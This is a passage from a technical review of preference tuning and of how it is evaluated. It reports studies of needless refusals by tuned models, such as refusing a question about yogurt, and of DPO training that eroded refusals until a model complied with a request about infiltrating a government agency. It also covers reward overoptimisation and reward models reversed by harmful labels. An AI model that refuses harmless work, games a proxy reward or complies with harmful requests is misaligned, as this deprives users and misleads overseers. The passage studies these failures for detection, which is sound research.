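In the background section's worked example, the reward margin grew although both answers became less likely. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which GPT-2 Medium was trained on only 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected answers fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap between them therefore grew from 11.7 to 128.6. Someone who logged only reward margins would have seen steady progress and missed the 61-unit fall in the log-probability of the chosen answers.

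In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as occurring when training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers in the training set. Other answers must then have become more likely. The displacement is benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as answers with the opposite meaning. Loss, margin and reward accuracy can be identical in both cases because they are calculated without the answers that became more likely.

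### Why a third answer can gain

The example with answers A, B and C in the previous section showed that the DPO loss permits this outcome. To see why training might produce it, we need to look at how a model chooses a token. The model computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, from the text so far and compares it with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. A better match gives the token a higher score, and the scores determine the probabilities.

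Suppose the internal state is a single number $h$, which starts at 0. The vocabulary has three words, with the values 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Each word's score is a fixed starting score plus the word's value times $h$. The preference pair has "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one. Raising $h$ would raise the score of "Never" more than that of "No", so training has to lower $h$. Lowering $h$ by 1 reduces the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, but raises that of "Yes" by 1.

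| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | DPO loss ($\beta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, $h = 0$ | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.693 |
| $h = -1$ | 0.316 | 0.017 | 0.667 | 0.644 |
| $h = -2$ | 0.060 | 0.001 | 0.939 | 0.598 |

The loss falls at each step and reward accuracy is 100%. Ranking accuracy was already 100% before training, so likelihood displacement is a separate failure from the one Chen and colleagues found, in which training did not correct wrong rankings.

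If the rejected word is "Yes" instead, training raises $h$. At $h = 2$ the probabilities are 0.49 for "No", 0.51 for "Never" and less than 0.01 for "Yes". The chosen word again loses probability, but to another refusal, so the displacement is benign.

Razin and colleagues prove the general version for one pair of one-token answers. Apart from an amount that is the same for all tokens, the log-probability of any third token $z$ changes in proportion to

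$$v_z \cdot (v_w - v_l),$$

where $v$ stands for the vectors of the third, chosen and rejected tokens. If the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, most of what they have in common cancels in the subtraction, and what is left may have little to do with the meaning of the chosen token. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part of the difference that points along the vector for "No" has length 0.16, and the part at right angles to it has length 3.14.

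The toy model omits changes to the token vectors, which in real training push the chosen token's probability up. Razin and colleagues show that in the one-pair setting, the chosen token cannot lose probability if training changes only these vectors and keeps the internal state fixed. The drop comes from changes to the internal state, which every token shares.

### One prompt and one-word answers

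To test the theory in as simple a setting as possible, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with a one-token chosen answer and a one-token rejected answer. The prompts came from the Persona dataset and asked whether the model would make a given statement. Each model first had SFT on one-word answers and then 100 steps of DPO. The team did ten runs per word pair, each with a different prompt, and discarded any run in which the loss rose at any step.

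| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes; other spellings of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah; other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never; other spellings of "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

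These are the largest falls between any two points in training, averaged over runs, so the word may have recovered later. The more detailed results for OLMo-1B suggest that the reversal of meaning was temporary. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average, and it was among the top gainers in all eight runs that the team kept. By step 25, a lower-case "no" with a space in front, which the model treats as a different token from "No", had gained 0.90. In the Llama runs with "Sure", each of the opposing words was among the top gainers in only one run out of five, and by step 25 "Sure" was well above its starting probability.

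The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a chosen answer can lose most of its probability while the loss falls, and weaker evidence that the opposite answer remains the most probable. It also rules out several earlier explanations, such as conflicts between training pairs or the length of the answers. Some researchers had attributed the drop to the SFT stage, but without SFT the chosen words still lost probability in all three models. Words with a different meaning gained notably only in Gemma-2B.

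### Refusal training that reduced refusals

In the more practical experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. The researchers took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, held out 15%, and had each model write two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were always preferred to non-refusals, and when both answers were of the same type, a small reward model picked the better one. The researchers then trained each model on its own answers with one epoch of DPO.

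| | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO | Change in log-probability of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

These refusal rates are for the training prompts. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts, so the models had not merely overfitted. The models also had not traded safety for helpfulness, because nothing in the data rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests.

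The training loss did not reveal that refusals were being lost. Razin and colleagues had chosen the learning rate by requiring that the loss end lower than it began. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, an average loss below its starting value of $\log 2$ guarantees a positive average reward margin. A developer watching either quantity would have concluded that the model was learning the preferences in the training pairs, which was true in a narrow sense.

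For over 70% of the prompts, the model had refused twice, so the chosen and rejected answers were both refusals, much like "No" and "Never". DPO lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, which also lowered the probability of the chosen one. One prompt asked for steps a terrorist organisation could take to infiltrate a government agency. Gemma-2B-IT refused it twice before DPO and complied afterwards.

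The effect is probably larger in this set-up than it would be in ordinary use. The team chose the highest learning rate that kept training stable and used only a few hundred prompts of a single kind, whereas a production model is trained on refusals among many other tasks. But a developer who samples training answers from a fairly safe model to make it safer will collect many pairs in which both answers are refusals, unless those pairs are filtered out.

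### Finding the responsible pairs

Longer answers involve many internal states, one for each token. Let $a$ be the sum of the states from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen answer, and $b$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) of the pair is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = a \cdot b - \lVert a \rVert^2 = a \cdot (b - a).$$

A high score means that the rejected answer's hidden states point in the same direction as the chosen answer's and extend further. The theory predicts that training on such pairs lowers the chosen answer's probability the most. Computing the scores takes one pass through the dataset with the model before preference fine-tuning.

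Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on UltraFeedback, a large set of general instructions with rated answers, and on AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by CHES, took a group of 512 pairs at each of five points along the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell more in groups with higher scores, in the predicted order, and rose in groups with low scores. Two simpler measures of similarity did not identify the harmful pairs. One counted the edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and the other compared only the final internal states.

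CHES partly measures length, however. In current models, the states for different answers nearly always point in roughly the same direction, so a longer rejected answer gives a larger $b$. If every token added the same unit vector, a 200-token chosen answer and a 400-token rejected one would score $200 \times 400 - 200^2 = 40{,}000$, and swapping the labels would give $-80{,}000$. The refusal experiment therefore used a length-corrected version, which gave higher scores to pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals than to pairs with one of each.

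They then trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest corrected scores, about 18 pairs, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. Less training alone would explain a smaller drop, but not a rise.

The team also tried adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer. Another change was to replace the model's own answers with human-labelled answers from a range of models, always pairing a refusal with a non-refusal.

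| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Chosen log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO, lowest 5% by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

The chosen answers became much less probable even in the filtered runs, which produced more refusals. A model can become less likely to give the particular refusals in its training data and still refuse more often, if the probability moves to other refusals. A drop in the log-probability of the chosen answers is therefore at most a warning that refusals may have been lost.

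### When a falling likelihood is expected

Rafailov and colleagues, in their study of over-optimisation, expect the chosen answers to lose probability because SFT on those answers has already made them typical of the reference model. The average log-ratio of the chosen answers is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

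KL divergence is never negative, so the average can't rise above zero, and this average falls as the model moves away from its reference. The model has to move to improve, and its win rate does rise early on, so they conclude that some decrease is even necessary in the standard pipeline.

The argument is sound, but it covers only how far the model has moved, not which answers have become more likely. It also roughly applies to the refusal experiment, where the models themselves had written the chosen answers. Those answers were expected to become less likely, and the harm came from the kind of answer that replaced them. A Reddit post has many acceptable summaries, so probability lost by one can easily move to another. Answers to an unsafe request either refuse or comply, and if the training pairs contrast one refusal with another, nothing in them keeps the model from shifting toward compliance.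 Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record.

Whether a decrease is necessary also depends on where the chosen answers come from. The human-labelled refusals came from other models, and they became more likely during training without the trained model refusing less often.

Even when the displacement starts out harmless, it can become harmful if training continues. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and compared it with the untuned model on 512 held-out examples. With GPT-4 as the judge, the tuned model's summaries won 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Chosen answers had already lost probability during the first epoch, before the tuned model fell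 behind. Of the chosen answers that lost probability in that epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three epochs.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The most direct remedy is to add a penalty to the loss whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model, as DPO-Positive does (Pal et al., 2024). The SFT term in the refusal experiment serves the same purpose. With it, refusals rose instead of falling, but they rose less than with filtering, even though the SFT term was far better at keeping the chosen answers likely.

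Pipano and colleagues instead change the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If $t$ is an answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, the KL penalty corresponds to the function $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. They prove that the DPO loss stays the same if the penalty covers only the stored answers. Under that penalty, if some unseen answer earns at least as high a reward, the best solution cuts every stored answer to 37% of its original probability or less. Their method, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. It prevented the damage but never clearly beat the untuned model, with a win rate against it that stayed between 50.6% and 51.0% over the four epochs in which DPO's fell to 34.7%.

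*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) weakens the push against a rejected answer once the model assigns it a very low probability. The method multiplies the rejected answer's loss term by a number between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the average probability of the answer's tokens drops. Mouiche and Bahi compared it with other methods on Pythia-410M and Anthropic's dialogue data. The figures are changes in log-probability relative to the SFT model.

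| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO and Gate-DPO widened the gap by the same amount, but IPO lowered the log-probability of unrelated answers over five times as much. Under DPO, the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85, while that of every other output fell. Cal-DPO, an earlier method that ties the implicit reward to a fixed target, performed almost as well as Gate-DPO, so most of the benefit doesn't require the gate. Mouiche and Bahi report that judges preferred gated models' answers. These figures come from a small model and don't include refusals.

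Other results are harder to connect with displacement. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) restricts tuning to rotations that keep the internal states close to the reference model's. It reports gains of up to 3.27 points on AlpacaEval 2 and of 6.2 to 7.5 points over the best competing method on MT-Bench. MT-Bench normally runs from 1 to 10, so the second figure must use a different scale. Both benchmarks measure general answer quality, and neither measures whether a model has stopped refusing. *ACPO* (2026) addresses displacement more directly, in models that process images as well as text. Its method keeps the implicit reward of the chosen answers steady, whereas under DPO that reward drops markedly after step 1,000.

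So far, choosing better pairs is the best-supported way to protect refusals, because it is the only one of these remedies that has clearly raised the refusal rate in tests. None of the 2026 methods has a comparable result.

### What to log besides reward accuracy

Developers should look at the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, not just at the difference between them. Hugging Face's trainer already records both. It also helps to track the share of chosen answers that have become less likely than under the reference model, because an average can hide a group of pairs whose chosen log-probabilities are falling quickly.

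They should also track some answers that belong to no training pair. Mouiche and Bahi's measurements suggest tracking unrelated answers and the model's own most likely output. If unrelated answers lose far more probability than chosen ones while the most likely output gains probability, the model is concentrating probability on a few responses. For refusal training, it makes sense to include some stored answers that comply with the unsafe prompts, although any one of these answers can become less likely while compliance as a whole becomes more common.

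For that reason, the most important entry is the refusal rate, measured on answers that the model writes to held-out unsafe prompts. It was the only quantity in the refusal experiment that separated the harmful runs from the filtered ones, since the chosen answers became less likely in both. In the OLMo-1B runs, the surge in "Yes" was over by step 25, which is a reason to start measuring within the first few steps. The sampled answers can also be used to estimate the KL divergence with little extra computation.

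Before training starts, a developer can count how many pairs contain two answers of the same type, or rank the pairs by length-corrected CHES and read the top-ranked ones. In the refusal experiment, the count alone would have raised suspicion, because more than 70% of the prompts had two refusals.

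## Scoring by reward models that took no part in training

General quality is harder to score than refusals, where a judge only has to decide whether an answer is a refusal. In RLHF, the reward model already rates every answer during training, but its scores exaggerate the improvement because training selects the answers it rates highly, including those it overrates. A second reward model that took no part in training can score the same answers, and the difference between the two scores indicates how much of the gain is real.

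### A proxy and a gold standard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) developed this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more preference labels than they could afford to buy, so they used a reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as chosen. The team then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs.

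They optimised answers against a proxy in two ways and scored the results with both models. One was reinforcement learning on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model stays as it is but writes $n$ answers to each prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from ordinary sampling is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

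which is 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n = 60{,}000$.

At low KL divergence both scores rose. As the divergence grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score levelled off and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula that Rafailov and colleagues later fitted to DPO win rates. For best-of-$n$ it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

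where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so the later results were a real test of it.

Part of the gap between the scores is what one would expect from any noisy measurement. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score $s$, the average true quality is

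$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and noise vary equally, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality. Under this model, though, true quality never falls as the proxy score rises, so noise alone can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

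Larger proxies and more preference data improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance, and training for four passes over the data instead of one did not improve the gold score. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The team warns that this result may depend on their training settings.

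KL divergence was also a poor way to compare the two methods, because both the rise and the fall occurred at much higher KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-$n$. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for another.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with newer models to find out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They prove that, in a simplified setting where gold rewards are normally distributed, the average gain in gold reward cannot exceed

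$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards across answers, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger $K$ no longer raises the limit but still allows over-optimisation. More data therefore justifies only a slightly larger KL divergence, because the logarithm grows slowly.

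On 128 new prompts, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as the number of comparisons, $M$, rose from 600 to 300,000. Over that 500-fold increase in data, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the evidence for sharply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for this exact curve. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model without training a new one, so reinforcement learning might behave differently.

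### Refusing a question about yogurt

Developers can score their models' answers with a reward model that someone else has trained. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On*, did this for MAESTRO, a method that trains one language model to follow whatever priorities the user states in the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. They tuned LLaMA-2-7B on prompts from HH-RLHF and, separately, on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful requests. One reward model scored harmlessness and another scored helpfulness. Both were also trained on HH-RLHF pairs.

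The team compared MAESTRO with other methods at 11 settings of the priorities. Plotting average harmlessness against average helpfulness gives a curve for each method, and a curve further out means a better trade-off. Hypervolume, the area that the curve encloses, sums this up in one number. These are the values on BeaverTails under the reward models used in training:

| Method | How it serves different priorities | Hypervolume |
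|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | One model, reinforcement learning | 10.59 |
| Bone Soups | Merges models trained on mixed priorities | 9.48 |
| Rewarded Soups | Merges one model per objective | 8.79 |
| Panacea | One model, priorities set inside the network | 7.72 |
| Rewards-in-Context | One model, SFT with target scores in the prompt | 6.60 |

Lee and colleagues then rescored the same answers with reward models that no method had used in training. MAESTRO still had the outermost curve on both datasets, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the methods based on reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the particular reward models used in training rather than the qualities those models were meant to measure. That is plausible, since the method trains on the reward models' own scores. They also write that it does well under the training rewards, but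 on BeaverTails it was already last under those rewards. Rescoring there made it look worse but didn't overturn the ranking.

Rescoring the HH-RLHF answers showed that all the methods shared a fault: when the prompt gave harmlessness a high weight, the tuned models refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while the held-out one gave them negative scores. Under the training scores, refusing had seemed an acceptable way to gain harmlessness at the expense of some helpfulness. Under the held-out scores, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's curve was worse for both.

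A comparison between methods could not have revealed this fault, because every method was trained with the same reward model. BeaverTails could not reveal it either, because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct. Lee and colleagues therefore consider BeaverTails the cleaner comparison, which makes sense for ranking methods, but HH-RLHF was more useful for finding side effects. It also contains harmless questions, and a new judge can detect needless refusals only if the test includes prompts that the model should answer.

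The disagreement between the reward models doesn't show which one is wrong. In this case, reading the answers is enough to decide, because there is no good reason to refuse a question about yogurt. With subtler disagreements, someone would have to read a sample of the answers on which the two models differ most.

### Accuracy on pairs from other sources

Before using a reward model, developers usually test it on stored preference pairs. The result depends heavily on where those pairs come from. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with separately trained explicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained each of three language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on one of three preference datasets, then tested the rewards on new pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others.

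On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52.4% of the comparisons, close to an even split. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in 95.2%. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most under such shifts. These losses were modest but almost always in the same direction, and a validation set from the training dataset would not have revealed them.

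Datasets differ in both their prompts and their answers, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same group of people had labelled. In another, they kept the UltraFeedback dataset's prompts but used new answers from versions of Llama 3 8B. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both tests. The second test is especially relevant to tuning, because a tuned model writes answers that differ from those in the original pairs.

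Some validation sets already contain such a change. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's early work on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of three sizes. Each preference pair compares summaries from two sources, such as two versions of a model. The training pairs cover 47 combinations of sources, and the validation pairs cover 241. A reward model can therefore be less accurate on the validation pairs without having memorised the training pairs. Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models on this data and found lower validation accuracy for the implicit reward than for the separate reward models, in line with Lin and colleagues' results.

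Accuracy on new pairs from the training dataset can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied weak-to-strong learning, in which a small reward model labels the data for a larger one, to test whether a capable system can learn from a less capable supervisor. They trained on one dataset and tested on others in the same broad category, helpfulness or harmlessness. The table gives the larger model's lead over the smaller one, in percentage points of accuracy.

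| Training method and models | Trained on | Lead on new pairs from that dataset | Lead on pairs from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Qwen | Anthropic Harmless | +1.48 | +0.52 (RAIL) |
| SEAM, Llama | HelpSteer3 | −15.67 | +9.95 (Anthropic Helpful) |
| ANCHOR, Qwen | HelpSteer3 | +0.33 | −2.61 (Anthropic Helpful) |

SEAM has the strong model write the reasoning behind each label, while the weak model makes the final choice. It transferred well, though testing it only on its own dataset would have made it look like a failure. ANCHOR, Le and colleagues' remedy, keeps the reward model's internal states close to those of the original language model. It was the best or joint best method in 41 of 60 comparisons, but the table shows that it does not guarantee transfer.

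Another common measure divides the student's lead over its teacher by the lead that a large model trained on correct labels has over the same teacher. In one run it reached 1,537.5%, mostly because the denominator was tiny, and the same model did worse than its teacher on another dataset.

A reward model may transfer poorly from one dataset to another because the people who labelled them had different ideas of helpfulness, rather than because the model learned something superficial. In that case, no single reward model could agree fully with both sets of labels.

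### A thousand pairs that reverse a reward model

Transfer can also spread a fault. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested whether reward models are prone to emergent misalignment, in which language models that learn to do harm in one narrow area then misbehave in others. They continued training two strong public reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions or 1,000 to financial ones, with the harmful answer in each pair labelled as chosen. The harmful and sound answers were matched for length and for how cautiously they were worded.

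As a control, they trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was chosen. They tested all versions on 799 new pairs covering eight kinds of advice. They also wrote pairs for eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A different language model had written the 799 advice pairs, so the reward models couldn't succeed on them by recognising the style of the training answers. The table shows how often the Llama-based reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score.

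| Test pairs | Before | After politeness training | After harmful medical training | After harmful financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0% | 22.2% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Financial advice | 0% | 3.0% | 83.0% | 100% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 13.0% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Relationship advice | 0% | 2.0% | 55.0% | 90.0% |
| All eight kinds of advice | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |

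On the seven kinds of advice that each version had not trained on, the average was 86.0% after medical training and 97.3% after financial training. (The overall figure for financial training is 95.5% instead of 97.6% in another table in the paper, but this does not change the conclusion.) The effect was much weaker on the open-ended questions, which are less like the training data.

The politeness control shows that the reversal came from the harmful labels and not just from further training on a narrow topic. Still, the politeness training raised the preference for harmful answers from 0% to 9.5% and cut the average margin in favour of sound answers from 37.1 to 3.0. Both kinds of training also made the model's internal representations of sound and harmful answers much more alike, but only training on the harmful labels moved those of harmful answers towards the direction that earns a high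 reward.

A developer relying on a general benchmark would have had little warning. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models that covers factual accuracy, maths, instruction-following and safety, the Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after financial training and to 78.5 after medical training. Both scores were still above the 77.9 that the study's second reward model, based on Qwen, achieved before any harmful training, so a developer choosing by overall score would have preferred either reversed model to a sound one. The safety score fell more, from 96.3 to 89.8 and 85.3 respectively, but a developer who had never seen the original score might have accepted these results too.

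Puri and Prakash also trained ordinary language models on the same harmful pairs. DPO looked more harmful than SFT when the models ranked stored pairs of answers, but less harmful when they wrote their own. After DPO, the length-corrected ranking of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favoured the harmful answer in 66.8% to 71.2% of test pairs, up from 24.8%. After SFT on the harmful answers alone, the figure was 54.2% to 56.1%. When the tuned models answered the open-ended questions themselves, 1.2% to 8% of the SFT models' answers were misaligned, compared with none of the DPO models' 800.

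### Whether accuracy predicts the tuned model's quality

An experiment by Lin and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that a better reward model leads to a better language model. They tuned Gemma 2B with DPO, then trained it for two more rounds in which it wrote new answers and a reward model labelled them. One version used the implicit reward and the other an explicit reward model. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, corrected for length.

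| Source of labels | After first DPO | After one more round | After two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Both versions started from the same model and used the same new prompts, so the difference comes from the reward. In the main experiments, the two kinds of reward were about equally accurate on new pairs from the training dataset and differed mostly on other datasets. Accuracy on other datasets therefore seems to be the better predictor, although this result comes from a single small model.

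Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. The same gold model labelled both the training and held-out pairs. Huang and colleagues found that reward model accuracy and final win rates both rose with model size, but they enlarged the language model and the reward model together, so it's unclear how much the accuracy contributed to the win rates.

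Accuracy also ignores the size of the rewards, which affects the result of RLHF. According to the formula in the background section, the best model under the RLHF objective depends on the reward divided by the KL penalty $\beta$. Dividing every reward by 12 therefore has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 12, and the tuned model stays much closer to its reference. Puri and Prakash's politeness training shrank the average margin by about this factor, but the sound answer still won on 90.5% of pairs, down from 100%. Unless the developer rescaled the rewards, the reward models from before and after this training could produce quite different language models despite similar accuracy.

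### Errors that two reward models share

A second reward model can detect only errors that it doesn't share with the first. Gao and colleagues list this among the limits of their own design, since reward models tend to be substantially correlated. An extension of their noise model shows how much this can matter. Suppose both scorers measure true quality plus a shared error, such as a liking for long answers, and each adds some noise of its own. Let the variances be 2 for quality, 1 for the shared error and 1 for each scorer's noise, with all parts normal and independent. If selection against the first scorer raises its score by 4, the expected gains are:

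| | Gain |
|---|---|
| Score from the reward model used in training | 4 |
| Score from the held-out reward model | 3 |
| True quality | 2 |

The held-out scorer reveals only half of the exaggeration. If the two scorers shared the entire error, both would show a gain of 4 and would seem to confirm each other.

A scorer with a different name or underlying language model may not be independent enough. Puri and Prakash's two reward models are built on Llama and Qwen, but both come from the same series, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. Using one for training and the other for evaluation would test whether the gain depends on the underlying language model, but would barely test whether it depends on errors in the pairs. A scorer trained on labels collected from different people under different instructions would be a stronger check.

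Separately collected labels can still contain the same mistake if people tend to make it. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers sometimes choose answers that only appear to do what they want. A reward model trained on such choices learns to give high scores to answers with that appearance, and so will a second one trained on similar choices by other people. Detecting this error requires a test that determines the right answer without relying on people's preferences.

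## TruthfulQA before and after preference tuning

The best-known test of that kind is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, whereas on most tests larger models do better. Lin, Hilton and Evans attributed this to larger models imitating web text more closely, including its popular errors. They suggested that fine-tuning with a different objective would improve truthfulness more than making models bigger.

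Preference tuning has a different objective, and researchers have since used TruthfulQA to measure its effect on truthfulness. Some found that it raises the score, and others that it lowers it. Knowing how each study scored the answers and which model it used as the baseline makes the results easier to reconcile.

### Written answers, MC1 and MC2

In the written form of the test, the model answers each question in a sentence or two. Human raters, or a version of GPT-3 trained to predict their ratings, then decide whether the answer asserts anything false. A model could score 100% for truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" to every question, so a second rating records whether each answer is informative.

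The multiple-choice forms use stored answers. For MC1, each question has one true answer and several false ones. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each answer given the question, without showing the model the list, and awards a point if the true answer has the highest probability. For MC2, the list can include several true answers, and the score is their combined share of the total probability across the list.

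Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.34 to a question's one true answer and 0.36, 0.20 and 0.10 to its three false ones. After tuning, the figures are 0.37 for the true answer and 0.35, 0.18 and 0.10 for the false ones. The MC1 score for this question rises from 0 to 1, while the MC2 score rises from 0.34 to 0.37. A small shift in probability can therefore change the overall MC1 score a lot if the true answer and the most probable false answer are nearly tied on many questions.

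Many later evaluations list all the options in the prompt and ask the model to pick one. This format is often still called multiple-choice TruthfulQA, but it lets the model compare the options, which the original scoring did not.

### How large a change has to be

With 817 questions, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{817}} \approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 3.4 points on either side. For two models tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 2.4 points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points would be weak evidence that one is more truthful.

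Before-and-after comparisons use the same questions twice, which usually makes them more precise. If tuning corrects $b$ answers and spoils $c$ others, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

A model that corrects 60 answers and spoils 80 loses 2.4 points, with a standard error of 1.4. A model that corrects 5 and spoils 25 also loses 2.4 points, but with a standard error of 0.7, so the evidence of harm is much stronger. A table of accuracies doesn't contain these counts, and without them it's safest to treat changes of less than about 3 points as unclear.

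### A fall of 25%, mostly before preference tuning

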